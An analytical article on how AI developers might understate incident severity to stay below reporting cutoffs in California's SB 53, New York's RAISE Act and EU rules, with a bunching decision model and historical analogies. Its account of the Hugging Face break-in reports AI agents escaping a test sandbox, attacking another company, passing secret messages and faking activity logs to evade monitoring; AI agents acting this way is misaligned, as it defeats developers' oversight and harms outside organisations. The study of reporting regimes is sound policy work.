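# Detecting strategic underclassification of AI incidents near legal severity cutoffs

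## How a fixed cutoff can lead to bunching just below it

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm. Since September 2025, the governors of California, New York and Illinois have each signed a law regulating the companies that build the most capable AI systems, and Dunne (2026) thought the three laws were probably coordinated. California's law, SB 53, already requires these companies to report their most serious incidents to the state. Part of the test for which incidents count is whether a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Each of these numbers is a *cutoff*, the level of harm at which a legal duty begins. The *severity measure* is the quantity compared with the cutoff, whether a count of casualties or a sum of money.

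A company may have to report to the state if its AI system does $1.05 billion of damage, but not if it does $990 million. The company estimates the damage itself, so it has a reason to arrive at the lower figure. If many companies did this, their records would contain too many incidents just under $1 billion and too few just over it. Economists call such a pile-up *bunching*. In *Bunching*, Kleven (2016) traces the study of it to taxation and notes that researchers have since used the method in many other fields.

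There is not yet a public set of AI incident reports that researchers could check for bunching. SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and the state's first anonymized summary is due no earlier than January 2027. For now, the reasons to expect bunching are companies' incentives and what happened under comparable rules elsewhere.

### Who decides how bad an incident was

Under SB 53, developers classify their own incidents. According to the text of the law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a company has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" (the law's name for a reportable event) to file a report explaining why the incident qualifies. A company that concludes an incident does not qualify files nothing, and no official sees its reasoning. Members of the public can also file reports, but they will seldom have the system logs or loss estimates.

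New York's deadline gives the company a similar role. *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025) quotes a memo in which Governor Kathy Hochul described a 72-hour limit that runs from "the determination that a critical safety incident has occurred." The 72 hours therefore don't start until the company decides that such an incident has occurred.

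Several teams inside the company take part in the decision. In Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), OpenAI describes internal thresholds for escalating an incident and close coordination among its research, engineering, safety, legal, communications and policy teams. This is ordinary good practice, since somebody has to compare the facts with the law, but it also means that the people who would handle the lawsuits and press coverage take part in the response.

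There is a sensible reason to leave the first judgment to the company. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the frontier companies hold much of the relevant technical expertise, and that SB 53 pairs trust in their disclosures with government powers to verify them. Verification looks weak so far. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law & AI, says that nothing in SB 53 authorizes the state's Office of Emergency Services to demand a technical investigation or a follow-up report. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing in August 2026 that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

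That hearing concerned the year's best-known AI incident, in which OpenAI models escaped from a test environment in the summer of 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to a September report in Mission Local, a San Francisco news outlet, a state official testified that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. OpenAI published an account of it anyway. A company may therefore disclose an incident even when the law doesn't require it to, but one disclosure is weak evidence about other cases. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* raised the question of how many similar events other companies had chosen not to mention, which nobody in government could answer.

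### Notches, kinks and a small histogram

Kleven distinguishes two kinds of line at which people bunch: *notches*, where the total burden jumps, and *kinks*, where only the rate at which it rises changes. A fine of one cent for every dollar of damage beyond $1 billion would create a kink, because going one dollar over the line would add only a cent to the fine. A reporting duty creates a notch, because damage of exactly $1 billion requires no report, but one dollar more requires a full report, with everything that may follow from it. Notches give a much stronger reason to stay below the line, since a tiny change in the recorded figure avoids the entire burden.

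A hypothetical register covers many companies over many years and sorts its incidents by damage into bars $100 million wide. With no cutoff, the five bars from $800 million to $1.3 billion might hold 12, 10, 9, 8 and 7 incidents, declining gently because worse accidents are rarer. If companies had to report incidents above $1 billion, the same five bars might instead hold 12, 22, 2, 3 and 7.

The gentle slope is the *counterfactual distribution*, which is how severities would be distributed without a cutoff. The bar just below the line holds 22 incidents where the counterfactual has 10, so the *excess mass* is 12. The two bars just above the line hold 5 incidents where the counterfactual has 17, so the *missing mass* is also 12. These match because here every missing incident has moved to the bar just below the line. In real data, an analyst can't observe the counterfactual distribution and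 has to estimate it from the bars farther from the line.

Real histograms are also less tidy than the simplest theory predicts. In that theory, cases form a spike just below a notch and leave a completely empty stretch just above it, because anyone there would do better by moving. Anagol, Davids and colleagues (2022) note in *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions* that actual data show a blurred hump instead of a spike, and that some cases remain in the stretch that should be empty. The five incidents that stayed put in the imaginary register represent these remaining cases. Some companies will be honest, and some will have damage figures that too many outsiders already know.

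### Four ways to respond to the same line

A company can avoid the duty in more than one way, and one of them is entirely welcome. The table follows one incident that, without any response, would have caused $1.1 billion of damage and been logged at that amount. The entries come from the company's own incident log because the state may never receive a report of an incident below the cutoff.

| Response | Actual damage | Entry in the log |
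|---|---|---|
| Underclassification | $1.1 billion | One incident at $990 million |
| Non-reporting | $1.1 billion | None |
| Real reduction of harm | $990 million | One incident at $990 million |
| Splitting | $1.1 billion | Two incidents, at $600 million and $500 million |

*Underclassification* means recording an incident as less severe than the evidence supports, so that a duty does not apply. A company can do this without lying. If three reasonable methods put the damage at $960 million, $1.1 billion and $1.2 billion, it can pick the lowest, write down a defensible reason and believe it. An outsider could prove very little from one such choice, but fifty that all fall below the cutoff would be harder to explain, so a statistical test is useful.

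Companies can also cause bunching by actually reducing harm. A company might shut a system down an hour sooner, or pay to restore its customers' data, because it knows that the damage is approaching $1 billion. The law is meant to have this effect, but the resulting log entry looks the same as an underclassified one. A histogram alone cannot separate the two, so bunching does not prove dishonesty. General improvements in safety are less of a problem for the analyst because they shift the whole distribution toward smaller incidents, with no particular reason for a pile just under the cutoff.

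*Non-reporting*, leaving an incident out of the records or reports, creates a gap above the cutoff without adding cases below it. Economists call the choice of whether to appear in the data an extensive-margin response. Marx (2018), in *Dynamic Bunching Estimation with Panel Data*, showed that such responses can bias estimates of bunching, and found that standard methods overestimated it among charities. An analyst who sees a gap above an incident severity cutoff should therefore not assume that the missing incidents were recorded below it.

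A company can leave incidents unreported without making a decision about any particular one. The duty in SB 53 starts when the company discovers an incident, so a company that looks less carefully has fewer incidents to report. The Institute for Law & AI therefore wants California to require reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. Unclear law can also lead to incidents going unreported. In May 2026 OpenAI's agents (AI programs that pursue a goal through many steps on their own) flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the European Union's AI Office, and the Institute suggests that uncertainty over the scope of the European duty may be part of the reason.

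Splitting one event into several raises the number of incidents and lowers the size of each, and the pieces can land anywhere below the cutoff. If a $1.1 billion event is split in two, neither piece will be near $990 million unless the split is very uneven, so a test for bunching may miss splitting completely.

### Where the judgment enters

This matters mainly because measuring severity requires judgment. Suppose that an AI model, acting without human supervision, carries out a cyberattack that disables the computers of several hospitals for a week. Expressing the severity of that event as a number requires at least five judgments.

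SB 53 adds deaths and serious injuries together but does not define a serious injury. If 44 patients died, the total exceeds 50 only if at least seven survivors were seriously injured. A stroke patient who was treated late but recovered most of her speech could be counted either way. If the company counts six such patients as seriously injured, the total is exactly 50 and the incident falls just short of the cutoff.

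Under SB 53, harm counts only if the model "materially" contributed to it. Some of these patients were already gravely ill, so a company can dispute the model's contribution patient by patient, which lowers the count. It can also argue that the attack would have succeeded without the model. If that argument holds, the law doesn't cover the incident at all, whereas disputing individual patients might only lower the count to 49.

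A patient may die of complications four months after an incident. SB 53 does not specify when to stop counting deaths, and it permits an amended report but does not require one. A time limit affects which deaths are counted. *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (Fisman and Wang, 2017) reports that China 

counted a death as a road death only if the victim died within seven days of the crash.

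The cost of replacing ruined equipment surely counts toward the damage figure, but it is less clear whether to count canceled operations, overtime pay, a ransom, or the cost of rebuilding records from paper. SB 53 settles part of the question by including intangible property and excluding falls in share value. European law has no dollar figure and instead uses the standard of "serious harm to property." The Institute for Law & AI observes that "property" there seems to mean physical objects, and on that reading the Hugging Face break-in would have caused none of the relevant harm. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) found many terms in the European definition undefined or vague.

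It can be unclear what counts as a single incident. If the same software flaw let the model into three hospital groups over three weeks, that could be one incident with 60 casualties or three with 20 each. The events at OpenAI illustrate the difficulty. Mission Local reported that about 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, and that the company had noticed irregular activity as early as May. The number of incidents made no difference in that case, but a person adding up damages could reasonably have drawn the boundary of the incident in several places.

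Only some of these judgments produce bunching just below the cutoff. Trimming a casualty list or leaving out a category of loss lowers the severity measure a little at a time, and a company can stop as soon as the measure falls below the cutoff. Deciding that the model did not cause the harm, or that one event was three separate events, moves the incident well away from the cutoff. A company that can make such arguments could avoid every report without producing any bunching.

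### A decision model

A small calculation shows how far a company might go. Every number in it is illustrative.

Suppose that recording an incident's damage as above $1 billion costs the company $20 million in legal work, investigations, lost customers and management time. Suppose also that understating the damage by *d* million dollars has an expected cost of *d*²/2,000 million dollars. The expected cost is the chance of getting caught multiplied by the resulting loss, so a one-in-ten chance of losing $50 million counts as $5 million.

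An incident with true damage of $1.1 billion needs an understatement of $100 million to get down to the line. The expected cost is 100²/2,000, or $5 million, and the company avoids $20 million, so it comes out $15 million ahead. With true damage of $1.15 billion the expected cost rises to $11.25 million and understating still pays. At $1.25 billion it reaches $31.25 million, and the honest figure is cheaper. The break-even point is where

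*d*²/2,000 = 20, so *d*² = 40,000 and *d* = 200.

Understating damage is worthwhile only when *d* is below 200. Incidents with true damage between $1.0 billion and $1.2 billion therefore move below the cutoff, and larger ones stay where they are. In the imaginary register, this range held 17 incidents before the cutoff existed. Under the model, all 17 would move below the cutoff, whereas 12 did in the example.

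The result depends on the squared term, which makes an understatement twice as large cost four times as much. This seems about right for damage estimates. A figure that is $30 million too low can pass as ordinary disagreement among accountants, while one that is $300 million too low requires somebody to leave out a whole class of losses and more people to go along with it. Fisman and Wang make a similar assumption about officials who misclassify deaths, whose costs they call "plausibly convex," meaning that each further step costs more than the one before.

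The greater risk of larger understatements also explains why the incidents should land *just* below the cutoff. Once a company has lowered the recorded figure to $1 billion, understating it further adds risk and brings no benefit. If companies came to believe that auditors look hardest at figures between $950 million and $1 billion, they might understate by more. The bunching would then spread to lower figures and become harder to see.

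If expected penalties quadruple, the cost of understating becomes *d*²/500, the break-even point falls to *d* = 100, and the range halves to $100 million. Only incidents between $1.0 billion and $1.1 billion are then understated. The range is inversely proportional to the square root of the expected penalty, which makes it hard to end the practice with fines. Halving the range again would take sixteen times the original expected penalty. But because the expected penalty is the chance of detection multiplied by the loss, doubling both is enough for the first halving.

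The fine in SB 53 would do little to deter understatement, because it cannot exceed $1 million per violation. If the fine were the only penalty, a company that saved $20 million by understating an incident would come out ahead even if it were certain to be caught, no matter how large the understatement. Any deterrence has to come mostly from lawsuits, lost trust among customers and officials, and employees who refuse to take part.

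### What to expect, and what would prove it wrong

The model yields testable predictions. Bunching should grow with the cost of crossing the cutoff. If that cost were $80 million instead of $20 million, the range would double to $400 million. Bunching should also grow with discretion, because when defensible estimates vary widely, a small understatement carries almost no penalty. And it should shrink as the chance and cost of detection rise. Illinois may offer a comparison, since Dunne notes that its law is the only one in the United States that requires an independent audit of AI companies' safety practices, though it is unclear whether those auditors will look at how a company classifies its incidents.

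Bunching should be weaker for deaths than for damage estimates, because hospitals, coroners, families and reporters count the dead independently of the AI company. Even so, Fisman and Wang found signs of manipulation in official counts of accidental deaths, though less for fires and for accidents that killed three or more people, which are harder to conceal. The casualty threshold in SB 53 also includes serious injuries, which are easier to understate than deaths. If companies do shade the casualty count, they will probably do it by understating serious injuries.

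The prediction might fail, most obviously because a report may cost very little. SB 53 requires a date, a reason, a short description and a note on whether the incident involved internal use of the model, and it exempts the reports from California's public records law. Suppose that filing one costs $200,000 in lawyers' time and nothing else happens. The break-even point in the model drops to $20 million, so only incidents between $1.00 billion and $1.02 billion would move below the cutoff, and no histogram would reveal the shift. In Europe the cost might be lower still. The EU's code of practice for these companies states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and the Institute for Law & AI has proposed also shielding companies from sanctions if they report.

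The report itself may also account for little of the harm a disaster does to the company. A billion dollars of damage will be in the news whatever the company files. California's attorney general announced an investigation of the OpenAI break-in even though, according to the state, SB 53 required no report of it. If investigations and lawsuits follow from publicity, crossing the cutoff adds almost nothing to the company's troubles, and there is hardly a notch to respond to. The casualty cutoff may also give companies little reason to undercount, because SB 53 makes even a single death reportable when a developer loses control of a model. In those cases, a company gains nothing by lowering the count from 51 to 50.

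Fear of whistleblowers could hold companies back too. Understating damage by $150 million takes several people, any of whom might later talk, and SB 53 forbids retaliation against "covered employees" who report violations to the attorney general. The strength of this deterrent depends on who is protected. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility, and the final text covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety engineer who saw the logs would probably qualify, but an accountant told to leave a category of losses out of the total might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

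## Finding the cutoff in AI incident rules

An analyst looking for incidents bunched just below a legal cutoff first has to find the cutoff, which AI incident laws rarely state next to the duty to report. The duty is usually in one clause, the list of reportable events in another, and the level of harm in the definition of another term. In SB 53, an analyst has to read the definitions to see that the figure of 50 people applies to only one of the four kinds of reportable incident.

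### SB 53, clause by clause

California's *Senate Bill No. 53*, enacted in 2025, requires a "frontier developer" to report any critical safety incident involving its frontier models to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, and a frontier developer is a company that has trained or started training one. The law encourages reports about other models but doesn't require them.

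Four kinds of event are critical safety incidents:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk."
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk." Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count.

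The well-known numbers come in through the second item. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
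- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

A large number of casualties is therefore not enough. If a chatbot's wrong advice about drug doses killed 60 people, the second item would not cover the deaths, because the chatbot did none of those three things. It would probably also not cover a cyberattack on a hospital by a criminal gang that used an AI model and supervised it closely.

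For stolen weights and loss of control, the cutoff is one injured person. The rule also requires only "bodily injury," without the word "serious," so a broken wrist would qualify. Deception of the developer has no casualty or damage test. The company has to judge whether the episode shows that a catastrophe has become materially more likely, so there are no totals that could cluster below a cutoff.

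These differences give a company another way to avoid a report. Suppose an AI agent attacks a water utility and injures 12 people. If the agent had escaped its developer's control, one injury would be enough to make the incident reportable. If a customer told the agent to attack and then left it alone, the company could say it never lost control of the model, and the incident would be reportable only above 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. SB 53 does not define "loss of control," so the company can move the cutoff from one casualty to 51 by describing the agent's behavior differently, without changing the casualty count. A test for bunching at 50 would miss this because the company would still record 12 injuries.

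Property damage makes an incident reportable only if it meets the $1 billion test. If a model escaped control and destroyed $900 million worth of data but hurt nobody, the company would not have to report it unless the deception clause applied. Where the $1 billion test applies, so does the casualty test, and crossing either threshold makes the incident reportable. An incident with 55 casualties is reportable whether the damage was $990 million or $1.1 billion, so the company could not avoid reporting it by understating the damage. An analyst studying the damage figures should exclude incidents that cross the casualty threshold.

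The definition leaves unclear whether a catastrophic risk has materialized when an attack could have killed thousands but injured only 30 people. On the natural reading it has not, because the harm stayed below the cutoff, but the text refers to "harm resulting from" the risk and never states that the harm itself must pass 50. A company could also use the word "foreseeable" to argue that a disaster nobody foresaw was never legally a catastrophic risk, however many people it killed.

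Summaries of a law can get its cutoff wrong, so it is safer to read the text. The bill analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), at one point describes catastrophic risks as those causing "more than 50 deaths," which leaves out serious injuries. SB 53 also contains two definitions of a critical safety incident. The narrower one determines what a company has to report. The wider one, in the chapter on whistleblowers, helps determine which employees the law protects. It covers a theft of model weights even if the theft causes only property damage, and the models need not be frontier models.

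### The clock, the fine and the secrecy of reports

A developer has 15 days to report an incident, unless it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. In that case, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police instead of Cal OES.

SB 53 gives a company 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, which is a short time to add up a billion dollars of damage. A company might estimate $700 million in the second week and $1.2 billion four months later. The sensible reading is that the company discovers the incident when it reaches the higher estimate and has 15 days from then to report it, but SB 53 does not say this explicitly. It also does not require companies to keep estimating, so a company that stopped at $700 million would have an honest early estimate on file that was below the $1 billion cutoff.

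The duty to report covers every frontier developer, but the fine of up to $1 million applies only to large ones, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Only the attorney general can sue to collect it. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier version of the bill capped the fine at $10 million, and legislators also narrowed some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm.

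A separate clause forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The exception does not cover the duty to report, so a company that honestly estimated the damage at $950 million could in principle still face a fine if a court later found that it was $1.1 billion.

The public can't request the reports, but the attorney general and Cal OES may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Cal OES may also let companies comply by following an equivalent federal rule, even one that sends no reports to California. No such arrangement is publicly known yet, but one could leave California with an incomplete record.

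### New York and Illinois

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 set its cutoff at harm to 100 or more people. Governor Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to California's law, and the amended version uses California's cutoff of more than 50 people or more than $1 billion. It applies from January 1, 2027, so in December 2026 New York companies are still preparing for it. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

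The main difference for an auditor is the 72-hour deadline, which starts when the company makes its own determination. Three days after a large cyberattack, nobody has a reliable damage figure. The company can either report based on a guess or delay the determination until it has a better estimate, and delaying looks responsible whatever the motive.

Illinois enacted its law, S.B. 315, in mid-2026. KPMG describes it as based on the California and New York laws, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists incident reporting among the subjects that all three cover. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* names similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. If several states copy the same cutoff, a company that keeps one incident below it avoids several reports, which makes the notch larger. KPMG notes that the federal government may challenge or preempt some state AI laws, so the arrangement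 may not last.

### The European rules start at one death

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that, as of July 2025, only China and the European Union had made incident reporting mandatory for general-purpose AI.

The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" in Article 3(49). As DLA Piper quotes it, the term covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to any of the following:

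- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- infringement of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Under the EU rules, a single death is enough, even if its link to the AI system is indirect, whereas California requires the model to have contributed materially. The cutoff for all other harms is qualitative. For example, according to A&O Shearman, draft guidance from the European Commission makes violations of fundamental rights reportable only if they interfere significantly with those rights on a large scale. A company can still classify an incident as less than serious, but an analyst has no figure to plot on the horizontal axis of a histogram.

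The definition applies to two separate duties. Under Article 73, providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide on credit, must report a serious incident to national authorities within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days if someone died, and 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. Hunton gave August 2026 as the starting date, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until then, Article 73 is unlikely to produce many reports.

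Article 55 already applies to providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk." As quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, it requires them to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay." The code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies may sign to show compliance, gives signatories 2 days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Each period starts when the company learns that its model was involved.

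The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

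### Cutoffs at one crash and a thousand dollars

Carmakers have worked with much lower cutoffs since 2021, when the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued its Standing General Order on crash reporting. The order covers self-driving vehicles and vehicles whose driver assistance steers and controls speed while a human supervises. A crash can be reportable if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

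Under the version that took effect in June 2025, the company has five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to the hospital, strikes a pedestrian or cyclist, or sets off an airbag. For self-driving vehicles, the company must also report lesser crashes every month if it expects the property damage to exceed $1,000. Earlier versions had no dollar minimum for these monthly reports.

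Most of these tests are easy to verify. It is clear whether an airbag went off, and a hospital has its own record of who arrived. The $1,000 threshold leaves more room for judgment because the company estimates the repair bill, and it could reasonably put a scraped bumper at $900 or $1,300. The sums are small, but getting below the threshold takes little effort, and minor scrapes are far more common than billion-dollar disasters.

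Under US health privacy rules, a hospital or insurer must notify the federal health department within 60 days of discovering a breach of health data that affects 500 or more people. The department lists these breaches on a public website. Hospitals and insurers report smaller breaches to the department once a year. These rules would apply if an AI agent at a hospital exposed patients' records, though they were not written with AI in mind.

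| Rule | Severity measure | Cutoff | Who classifies | Deadline | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, catastrophic harm | People killed or seriously injured; property damage | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion | Developer | 15 days from discovery | Confidential; annual anonymized summary from 2027 |
| SB 53, stolen weights or loss of control | Deaths and bodily injuries | One person | Developer | 15 days from discovery | Same |
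| SB 53, deception of the developer | None | "Materially increased catastrophic risk" | Developer | 15 days from discovery | Same |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California | As in California | Developer | 72 hours from determination | Annual report by a state office |
| EU AI Act, Article 73, postponed for high-risk systems | Death; serious harm of several kinds | One death, otherwise "serious" | Provider | 2, 10 or 15 days | Reports go to authorities |
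| EU code of practice | Same, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | One death, otherwise "serious" | Provider | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Reports go to authorities |
| US vehicle crash order | Crash outcomes; property damage | One death, hospital trip, struck pedestrian or airbag; over $1,000 for monthly reports | Manufacturer or operator | 5 days, or monthly | NHTSA publishes individual crashes, partly redacted |
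| US health data breach rule | People affected | 500 people | Hospital, insurer or contractor | 60 days, or annual | Public list at 500 and above |

The company makes the first classification under all these rules, but the rules differ in how many outsiders can check it. A crash on a public street usually leaves a damaged car, a witness and perhaps a police report, while an AI agent misbehaving inside its developer's network may leave only the developer's logs.

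### The Hugging Face break-in

The OpenAI incident of July 2026 was the first prominent test of these rules. On July 16, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the agents were its own. They ran on two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, and had escaped during an internal test of hacking ability. KQED reported that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

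No public account of the escape describes any injury, or damage anywhere near $1 billion, so on those accounts it does not qualify as three of SB 53's four kinds of incident. One of the three is loss of control, which is what most people would call the escape. The loss-of-control clause requires no report if nobody is hurt, even when an AI system breaks out of its developer's test environment and attacks another company.

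Whether the incident counts as deception of the developer is a closer question. In the enacted law, only the deception clause excludes any evaluations, and it excludes only those designed to elicit deception of the developer. OpenAI's evaluation was designed to measure hacking. KQED described the exclusion too broadly when it wrote that the law "expressly excludes" this kind of evaluation. Mission Local, citing an independent investigation by the research nonprofit METR, reported that the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. A lawyer could plausibly call that deception to subvert monitoring, but would also have to show that the episode demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and people who agree on the facts could disagree about that.

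California nevertheless concluded that the break-in didn't meet the threshold, and Cal OES later told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. SB 53 also didn't cover cases disclosed by Anthropic and Meta in which their systems had gained unauthorized access to other organizations. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

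European law may have covered the same events. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the incident was reportable under the AI Act, though similar ones in the future may not be, and notes that OpenAI did tell the AI Office about it. The case is easiest to make under the code of practice, which lists serious cybersecurity breaches separately and doesn't require injury or financial loss. It is harder to make under the Act alone because Article 3(49) doesn't mention cyberattacks, so a break-in has to count as one of the harms the article does list, such as harm to infrastructure, rights or property.

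Some lawyers also argue that the Act's research exemption puts this kind of testing, and so the whole case, outside the Act, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The exemption covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so it fits the unreleased model better than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also seems odd to apply it to harm that a test does to an outside company. The question may soon get an official answer. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the AI Office was looking into the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, and Reuters, relaying a Bloomberg report, wrote on December 4 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month.

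In the United States the consequences came through other laws. Pennsylvania joined a coalition of 15 states demanding information from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). On November 16 California sued the company. The state relies on its Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, and wants penalties of $2,500 per violation and repayment of money people lost (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). It also wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the allegedly risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published.

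The case exposed a gap in coverage. California focused its reporting duty on injuries and very large losses, and the break-in caused neither. This isn't evidence of underclassification, because on California's reading the incident was far below any cutoff, so OpenAI had no need to understate a casualty count or a damage estimate.

### Has anyone been caught underclassifying?

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public case of an AI developer recording an incident as below one of these cutoffs when its own evidence indicated that the harm was above it. A few episodes are similar enough to be mistaken for such a case.

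California's complaint alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company." If true, the refusal is a serious failure to cooperate with an investigation. But if none of those incidents hurt anyone, caused catastrophic damage or met the deception test, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report them to Cal OES.

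The RubyGems incident, which OpenAI did not formally report to the AI Office, looks more like non-reporting than underclassification. The headline of Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* implies that a report was required, but the article says the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require one. It adds that the AI Office already knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported a separate complaint about risk assessments rather than incident reports. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had failed to publish assessments it had promised.

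The closest documented case to strategic underclassification comes from self-driving cars. In October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, then owned by General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had just struck, and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA but left out the dragging. In 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million, and later that year it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report and paid another $500,000. Cruise made the crash look less severe than its own evidence showed, but the omission did not get it out of filing, because the crash was reportable even without the dragging.

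Cal OES does not appear to have published a count of the reports it has received. Its first annual summary could show zero. With cutoffs this high, that would be the expected result whether every company was honest or underclassifying.

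## What happened when deaths were counted against a limit

The closest evidence on whether a casualty limit distorts the count comes from China. From 2004, each province had to keep its accidental deaths below a fixed yearly number, and exceeding it hurt officials' chances of promotion. The provinces also supplied the death counts, so they had a reason and an opportunity to underreport deaths.

### A ceiling on a year's deaths

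The State Administration of Work Safety, then China's national safety regulator, announced these "death ceilings" in February 2004 to cut accidental deaths by 2.5% that year. Each province had one ceiling for all accidental deaths and others for categories such as coal mining, railways, road traffic and fire. Provinces reported their deaths every quarter, and the *People's Daily* published the totals along with the year-end ceilings.

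Fisman and Wang collected these figures by hand for 2005 to 2012 and obtained some missing ones from the regulator. They studied eight categories, including overall deaths. For overall deaths, they had 248 observations, one for each of 31 provinces in each of the eight years. The average province reported about 2,960 deaths a year.

Because provinces differ so much in size, Fisman and Wang divided each province's reported deaths by its ceiling. A ratio of 0.98 means the province finished 2% under its ceiling. The average ratio for overall deaths was 0.94. Some clustering slightly below one is expected, since the ceilings closely followed the deaths reported the year before. But if nobody was responding to the ceilings, ratios of 1.01 should have been nearly as common as ratios of 0.99.

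Fisman and Wang found that ratios of deaths to the limit were only about a fifteenth as common just above one as just below it. They used a density test, which checks for a jump in the frequency of cases at the cutoff. The gap was −2.72 on a log scale, with a z-statistic (the gap divided by its standard error) of −4.23. Chance alone would produce a z-statistic this large less than once in a thousand tries. The other seven categories also had significant drops, which were smallest for fires and for workplace accidents that killed three or more people.

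Fisman and Wang then looked at each province's total after three quarters, when a province on course to finish exactly at its ceiling would have a ratio of about 0.75. They found no significant jump at 0.75 in any category except coal (p = 0.028), where many provinces were already close to their year-end ceilings. The drop in the other categories appeared only in the last quarter, when officials could see how many more deaths they could report without exceeding the ceiling. This timing is good evidence that officials were responding to the ceiling.

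The sharp drop is weaker evidence that officials were lying. A governor near the limit in November could shut the most dangerous mines until January. Fisman and Wang say they can't rule out real improvements in safety, because they had no reliable data on industrial output or safety spending, but they think manipulation explains the drop more easily.

A rough calculation supports them. The average province has about 740 deaths in a quarter. If deaths occur independently, chance typically moves that number by about 27, the square root of 740, which is almost 1% of the annual total. A governor who relied only on real safety measures and aimed for a ratio of 0.99 would therefore exceed the ceiling in roughly one year out of seven. Chance would also smooth out any sharp edge in the distribution, so a steep drop at a ratio of exactly one suggests that somebody adjusted the count after the deaths.

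### How officials could lower the count

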